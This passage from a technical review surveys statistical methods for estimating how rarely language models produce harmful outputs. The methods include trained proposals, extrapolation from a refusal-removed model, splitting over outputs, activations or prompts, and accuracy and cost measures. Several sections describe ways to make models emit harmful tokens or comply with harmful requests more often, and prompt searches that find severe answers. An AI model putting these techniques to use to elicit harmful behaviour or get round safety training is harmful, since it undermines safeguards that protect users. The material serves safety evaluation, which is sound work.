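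Changing the early tokens also adds noise, because the corrections for all the tokens multiply. Suppose the proposal changes 255 tokens that have no effect on the outcome, and the logarithm of each correction varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. These changes multiply the average squared weight by about 13, or by about 27,000 if the standard deviation is 0.2. If the proposal instead changes only the deciding token, raising its probability from 10⁻⁶ to one half, 100 samples give a relative error of 10%.

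### Training a proposal without harmful examples

A steering vector needs examples of the behaviour, which may not exist for a slip that happens once in a million runs. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, avoids this requirement by training the model to raise a quantity that every output provides, such as the log-probability of the target token. At each training step, the current proposal writes 128 outputs, and the program adjusts a small set of added weights to increase

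average of S(y) − λ × R(y)

Here S(y) is the target token's average log-probability over the positions of output y. R(y) measures how much the proposal's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. The program raises λ when a few outputs hold too much of the total weight, and lowers it when the weights are more even than necessary.

For GPT-2 Small and token events rarer than 10⁻⁷, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. The table compares several events by the number of outputs needed to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference. The first row averages ten events with 50-token outputs, and each other row covers a single event with 10-token outputs.

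| Event | Probability | Naive samples | Samples after training | Efficiency gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three tokens in order | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 |

This is a low standard of accuracy, because in each row for a single event the naive samples contain about three hits on average, just enough for 95% of runs to contain at least one. For the most common event, training takes more compute than it saves.

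These results are relevant to late decisions because the target token's probability seems to depend only moderately on the earlier text. On similar events, the splitting method that Yang and colleagues tried was slightly less efficient than naive sampling. But the sum over next tokens also works best on these events. For the rarest GPT-2 event, the sum would reach a relative error of 10% with about 5,600 ordinary outputs, while training a proposal takes 38,400. A proposal is more useful when a classifier has to evaluate the whole answer, or when several tokens together determine the outcome.

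### Routes that the proposal misses

Yang and colleagues divide the relative variance of a proposal's estimate into two parts:

relative variance = [(1 − r) / r + D / r] / N

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that fall in the event. D is zero if the proposal makes every harmful output more common by the same factor, and it grows when some become much more common than others. If the event has several routes, and the proposal treats all outputs on a route alike, then

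D = Σ (a² / b) − 1

where a is a route's share of the harm under the original model, and b is its share under the proposal.

Suppose a misplaced quotation mark causes 80% of the cases in which an agent deletes the wrong folder, and a wrong folder name causes the other 20%. The proposal makes half of all runs harmful, but only one harmful run in 10,000 involves a wrong name. D is then about 400, and the relative variance is 800/N. With 500 samples, about 97.5% of estimates include no run with a wrong name, and these are 20% too low on average. They look precise because their spread is only about 4%.

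Mixing in the original model gives some protection, and mixing whole outputs is safer than mixing at each token. If the original model supplies a tenth of the probability at every token, the correction can still reach a factor of ten per token, and these factors multiply. If it instead writes a tenth of the outputs from start to finish, and the program weights every output using the mixture of the two models, no weight can exceed 10. The variance is then at most about ten times that of naive sampling, but a small run will still rarely contain the missing route.

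### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid these weights by estimating how the rate of harmful answers changes between two models. They combine Qwen 3 4B with a version with its tendency to refuse removed. The combined model adds α times the original's logits (the scores that determine a model's token probabilities) to 1 − α times the other model's. They measure how often the combined model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1, which corresponds to the original model.

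For a late decision between two tokens, this straight line is well justified because the log-odds of the rare token change exactly linearly with α, and for small probabilities the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability. When many tokens contribute, the line is only an observed pattern. The less safe model must also make the mistake more often, but a model that no longer refuses requests is not necessarily more likely to misplace a quotation mark.

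The method used up to 30 times fewer outputs than naive sampling and did better than importance sampling with the less safe model as the proposal. The test used harmful requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts, and measured how well each method separated the requests that produced compliance at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. A method can rank requests well and still misjudge their probabilities. Also, if the true relationship is not a straight line, more samples won't make an extrapolation correct, as they would an importance-sampling estimate.

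### Searching among finished outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, score only complete outputs. Their program uses the random walk from the section on target strings, which cuts an output at a random position and rewrites the ending. For outputs of equal length, it keeps the new ending with probability

min(1, exp(b × (new score − old score)))

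A larger b pushes the search more strongly towards high scores. The program runs searches with several values of b and combines the results, which requires estimating how much more often the searches visit each output than the original model would produce it. The combined estimate approaches the true probability as the runs get longer.

Scoring finished outputs avoids guessing what an unfinished text will become, but it doesn't help with a strictly late-decided event. Every prefix that ends before the decision has the same probability p of leading to the event. If the program cuts an output back to such a prefix and generates a new ending, the event therefore still has probability p, however close the previous output came. For example, an answer with a threefold overdose scores higher than a correct one, but regenerating its dose is no more likely to produce a tenfold overdose than regenerating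 the dose in the correct answer.

The method is more promising when the early text matters but a prefix score doesn't reflect its importance. In the earlier example, an answer mistakes 44 pounds for 44 kilograms and later gives too high a dose. A classifier may flag the problem only once the dose appears. If the search then keeps this answer and rewrites only its ending, the early mistake remains and the new endings are more likely to contain overdoses too.

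In Yang and colleagues' test on five rare tokens, described earlier, this method found none of the three events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Iterative Unalignment produced the token in 17% to 62% of outputs for all five events, and its estimates were within 36% of the reference values. Yang and colleagues calculated that the random walk's computing budget was 1.38 times as large.

The comparison used the same values of b for every event, from 0.1 to 1.0. Even the highest value favours an output by a factor of only 2.7 for each unit of average log-probability, so the search might have found more with higher values. Dorman and colleagues, who published their paper before this test, experimented with how difficult a story is to read and how probable it is under the model. Both properties build up over the whole text, so an unfinished output gives the search more information about them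 than about a single rare token.

### Splitting over activations or prompts

Splitting can also work on the input instead of the output. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the underlying problem as estimating the probability that a random prompt makes a certain token the model's most probable next token. This event depends on a single calculation, so there are no unfinished outputs to score.

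Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to this problem with a method called GA-AMLS. Each particle is a last-layer activation vector, which determines the model's next token. After copying the high-scoring vectors, the program changes the copies slightly by adding random noise and pulling them towards activations typical of the input distribution. Since activations vary continuously, the particles can approach the event in small steps.

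GA-AMLS relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so if the fit is wrong, the estimate is biased even with many particles. Under measures that penalise overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better than the strongest earlier method on models with one and four layers, and about as well on a model with two. The earlier method tends to overestimate, so it can do better when the measure penalises underestimates much more heavily.

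*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits over prompts instead. Its method, RARETRAP, draws a vector of random numbers and turns it into a prompt by choosing nearby tokens in another language model's embedding space. The model under test answers the prompt, again without random sampling, and RARETRAP scores the finished answer. It keeps the vectors that led to the most severe answers, modifies them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold.

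This method requires access only to the model's answers. Eshra and colleagues tested it on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used as few as 200 answers for an estimate. They studied very long answers and, for the open models, repetitive ones. The estimated probability depends on which language model turns the vectors into prompts, so they describe the results as reference measures, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

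Both methods concern rare inputs, whereas splitting over outputs concerns rare samples from a given prompt. Suppose that after every prompt, an agent misplaces the quotation mark with probability 10⁻⁶. If the model always chooses its most probable token, the mistake never happens, so the probability over inputs is zero. With ordinary sampling, it happens about once in a million runs. Now suppose that one prompt in a billion makes the mistake the most probable choice. Splitting over prompts might find such a prompt, which splitting over the outputs of an ordinary prompt never would.

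Someone concerned about real use may need to consider variation between prompts as well as between outputs for the same prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to bypass the model's safety training, could change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. If a program can sum over the deciding token, it could estimate the probability of a mistake for each prompt and use that estimate as the score for splitting over prompts.

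## How are levels and checkpoints set, and how is a failing score detected?

A score only ranks prefixes. A splitting algorithm also needs thresholds between levels, token positions for the checkpoints, and a number of particles for each group. Poor choices leave the estimate unbiased but raise its variance, which a single result does not reveal.

### How many steps?

Levels work best when particles pass each one with about the same probability. A level with passing probability r adds (1 − r)/(rN) to the relative variance, and for a fixed overall probability the total is smallest when r is the same at every level. For an overall probability of 1/10,000, two levels with passing probabilities of 1/100 add a total of 198/N, while levels with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000 add 1,008/N.

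The table shows what is needed to estimate p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%, assuming an exact score and equally hard steps. The program scores every particle at the end of every step.

| Steps | Chance of passing each | Complete outputs | Scoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/1,000 | 199,800 | 399,600 |
| 3 | 1/100 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 1/10 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 3,280 | 29,500 |
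| 12 | 0.32 | 2,600 | 31,100 |
| 24 | 0.56 | 1,870 | 44,800 |

More steps always reduce the amount of text the model has to write, but the number of scoring calls is lowest at about nine steps and changes little between six and twelve. These figures are a best case, because real text can rarely be divided into equally hard steps at known positions.

### Groups that halve the upper tail

Liu and colleagues group prefixes by the classifier's score, with boundaries at the quantiles 1 − 2⁻ʲ for j from 1 to 11. The lowest group holds the bottom half of the prefixes, the next group a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Most prefixes are harmless, so if the boundaries were spaced at equal score intervals, many would separate prefixes that don't need to be distinguished.

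With 14,336 particles of equal weight, the highest group at the first checkpoint contains seven prefixes. If each of the 12 groups gets an equal share of the particles, the program makes about 170 copies of each of the seven and keeps about one in six prefixes in the bottom half. The top eighth of the prefixes then has three quarters of the particles.

This division relies on the score being right about the bottom half. If a share s of the harmful outputs comes from the lowest group at the last checkpoint, the gain cannot exceed 1/(6s), so the advantage is gone once s reaches 1/6.

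The particles also have unequal weights after the first checkpoint, so a given fraction of the particles no longer represents the same fraction of the probability. If the ranking stayed the same, the lower half of the particles would represent 98% of the probability. For the lowest group to hold half the probability, the program has to calculate the quantiles from the weights.

The highest quantile can still lie far below the target. For an event with probability 10⁻⁵, the top 1/2,048 of prefixes includes many that are still far from the event. Liu and colleagues therefore add fixed boundaries at scores closer to the threshold. A boundary that no prefix reaches uses no particles, because only occupied groups receive them.

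### Where to put the checkpoints

Liu and colleagues space their checkpoints evenly, but their proofs allow any positions. A checkpoint helps most between two unlikely steps. For an agent, placing a checkpoint at the end of each action is more natural than placing one after a fixed number of tokens.

An extra checkpoint generates no extra text, but it can add noise. Drawing copies at random with replacement drops about 37% of the prefixes in a group, even if the group keeps its size and all its members have equal weight. After four such checkpoints, only about 31% of the prefixes from the first one still have descendants. After 15, as in the 256-token experiments, 11% do. Losing prefixes does no harm while the members of a group have equal values, but otherwise each draw adds variance. A program can reduce this variance by calculating each prefix's expected number of copies and rounding it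 up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the expectation.

### Finer groups or more particles in each

Finer groups mix fewer unlike prefixes, but each receives fewer particles. With m groups and equal shares, the variance contribution of checkpoint k is

Cₖ = m × Σ π² (U + V)

Doubling the number of groups therefore helps only if it cuts the sum by more than half.

By the same formula, the increase from 12 to 16 clusters is unlikely to have caused the 91% underestimate in the ablations by Liu and colleagues. If the new clusters subdivide the old ones, Cₖ can rise by at most a third, though this limit does not apply exactly because k-means redraws all its clusters. Detecting a one-third difference in variance would take about 190 runs of each setting, even if the estimates were normally distributed. The experiment therefore does not show that 12 is the best number of clusters.

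A pilot run can estimate the best shares, but a group with no harmful outputs in the pilot may wrongly appear to need no particles. Dividing half the particles equally and the other half by the pilot estimates limits the damage, because Cₖ is then at most twice its value under equal shares.

### Checking a score before trusting a small estimate

The best first check of a score is on a milder event that naive sampling can measure. If that event has a probability of 10⁻³, 100,000 ordinary outputs give a reference with a relative error of 10%. The splitting run need not be repeated, since its weighted outputs give estimates at every threshold. In the rhinoceros test, splitting with the classifier's score alone was within 0.6% of the reference at the target threshold of 5, but 14.1% too high at the milder threshold of 3. The close agreement at 5 is mostly luck, because that reference rests on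 46 toxic stories and has a standard error of 15%, compared with 6% at the milder threshold.

A score should be used for the rare event only if it passes on the milder one, and even then it may fail, because the rare event can have different causes.

The next check is to repeat the run with new random tokens and compare the variance of the estimates with p(1 − p)/N, the variance of naive sampling. When p is unknown, the average estimate has to be used instead, which can make a poor score look excellent. In the two-step example with a tenth of the vulnerable prefixes missed, the true gain is 8.4, but the gain calculated from runs without a rare large estimate is about 84. Only one run in a hundred contains such an estimate, so it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

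A test that takes less compute is to run the method again with a different score. Both estimates are unbiased, so a persistent difference means at least one score is missing a route to the event.

The program should also record which prefix each particle came from. Trace every harmful output back to its ancestor at the first checkpoint, and let s be the share of the estimate that comes from a given ancestor. The effective number of ancestors is

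1 / Σ s²

If 1,000 harmful outputs all descend from one early prefix, this number is 1, and a run that had not drawn that prefix could have given a very different estimate. Counting ancestors at later checkpoints shows where the ancestry narrows. The estimate can be too low even when the count is high. Ordinary runs of the two-step example with 100,000 particles find about eight harmful outputs each, nearly all with different ancestors, but their estimates are still 10% too low on average.

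The last step is to find the checkpoint where Cₖ is largest. Liu and colleagues estimate each particle's prefix value from its harmful descendants, using the same weighting as for training labels from a splitting run. The variance of these estimates within each group then replaces U + V.

These variances are usually too high at early checkpoints because they include the randomness of all the text written later. Suppose every prefix in a group has value 1/1,000 at the next checkpoint, and each has one descendant. The true variance is zero, but the outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, have a variance of about 0.001. This problem disappears only at the last checkpoint, so it is safer to compare two scores at the same checkpoint than two checkpoints under the same score.

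If another score lowers Cₖ at the worst checkpoint, the original score was mixing unlike prefixes there. If no score lowers it, the values probably change sharply in the next segment, and another checkpoint inside that segment may help.

### Numbers that look reassuring

A run with no harmful outputs gives an estimate of zero, but this is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from naive sampling. If none of 14,336 naive samples is harmful, the probability of harm, p, is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. In a weighted ensemble that divides its particles equally among 12 groups, the lowest group holds half the probability but only a twelfth of the particles. Finding no harm in that group limits its contribution to p to about 1.3 × 10⁻³ at best.

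Agreement between runs can mislead in the same way, because runs that have all missed an event agree with each other. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the random walks that found none of the three rarest token events could still pass the Gelman–Rubin check, which compares the variation between runs with the variation within them.

A high share of harmful outputs says little about accuracy, and neither does the effective sample size, which Liu and colleagues calculate from the weights w of the harmful outputs:

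(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The formula for effective sample size treats copies of one prefix as independent. On the cabinet prompt, splitting with the classifier's score alone had an effective sample size of 751, and 97.3% of its outputs were toxic. With 751 independent outputs, the estimates would have varied by about 4% between runs, but their standard deviation was 2.6 times their mean. The best version in the comparison had almost the same effective sample size, 752, although its gain was nearly six times as high.

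The published effective sample size for random grouping, 4,085, must come from a different calculation, because this formula cannot give a value larger than the number of harmful outputs, which averaged about 14 per run.

### Measures for comparing methods

When the true probability p is known, the usual measure of error is the average of (estimate/p − 1)², which penalizes overestimates far more than underestimates. For p = 10⁻⁶, a program that always returns zero has an average error of 1, while naive sampling with 10,000 outputs has an average error of 100. In Yang and colleagues' results, the token with the greatest improvement over naive sampling by this measure had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and its estimates were widely scattered and much too low.

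They propose the quantile log error instead, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate / p)|

A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates lie within a factor of ten of the truth, and a zero estimate counts as an infinite error. The measure therefore shows when a method usually returns estimates that are far too low. But it leaves out the worst 5% of runs, so in the two-step example it would not reflect the one run in a hundred whose estimate is twelve times too high.

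Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that can treat the two directions of error differently:

loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from the true p to the estimate

Dividing the result by p^(2−α) makes errors on rare and common events count about equally. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too high gets the same loss as one ten times too low. A larger α penalizes underestimates more, and ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The table compares the measures, with ε set to a thousandth of p for the zero estimates.

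| Measure | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Absolute log error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 59 |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 993 |

The loss is also proper, meaning that someone unsure of p does best by reporting its expected value. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, the expected value is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under squared error on a logarithmic scale, the best report would be 10⁻⁵, which understates the expected number of harmful outputs by a factor of five. The weakness of the new loss is that its penalty for a zero depends on ε, so with a much smaller ε, a single zero can determine which method scores best.

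In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) evaluate the harmful outputs themselves. They drew 50 million short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 prompts, and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. A text pattern can detect each behaviour, such as profanity or a Chinese character. A method must build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses, and the benchmark measures how closely those responses match the ones the original model would give. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises the sampler for missing kinds of response, and the reverse divergence penalises it for producing responses the original model would be unlikely to give.

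The estimation error can be large even when the divergence is small. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes the wrong folder, the proposal almost never used a route responsible for 20% of the harm. Its forward divergence is only 1.3 and its reverse divergence 0.2, but its relative variance is about 400 times as large as it would be if the proposal used the routes in the right proportions.

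Splitting cannot be entered in the benchmark directly, because a submitted sampler must calculate its probability of writing any given response. The published responses are still a good test for splitting, since they give each behaviour's probability with a relative standard error below 5%. These tasks would be hard for methods that rely on graded scores, because the patterns only show whether the behaviour is present.

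### Counting the cost

Gain compares variances at the same number of samples, so it ignores how much each sample costs. A fairer comparison multiplies the gain by the cost of a naive sample and divides by the full cost of a sample under the method. The full cost includes

- every generated token, including those in dropped prefixes and discarded look-aheads;
- every scoring call, at checkpoints as well as at the end;
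- a share of the training and of any runs used to choose the settings.

The computation spent on scoring can cancel a modest gain. The best version on the cabinet prompt calls the classifier three times per story, while naive sampling calls it once. If a call took as much computation as writing a story, that version's gain would fall from 2.16 to 1.08, and the gain of the version that uses the classifier at every checkpoint would fall from 0.38 to 0.13.

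Yang and colleagues' running-time measurements show that training time can outweigh the savings in samples. On GPT-2 Small with ten-token outputs, training one proposal took 213 seconds, long enough to generate about 46,000 ordinary outputs. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, the trained method needed one-twelfth as many samples as naive sampling, but its efficiency was only 0.017 times that of naive sampling when training time was included.

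Xun and colleagues count model runs instead. Writing a response, calculating its probability and computing a gradient on it each count as one run, which they consider accurate to within a factor of two. They leave out calls to other models, such as one that writes candidate prompts, so the count understates the compute used by methods that depend on such calls. This rule would not suit splitting, where a separate classifier may use most of the compute.

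Comparisons often leave out the computation used to search for good settings. Testing 32 versions on the cabinet prompt, with 40 runs each, takes about 18 million stories, more than 17 times as many as that prompt's naive reference. That much computation is reasonable only if the chosen version also works on many other prompts.
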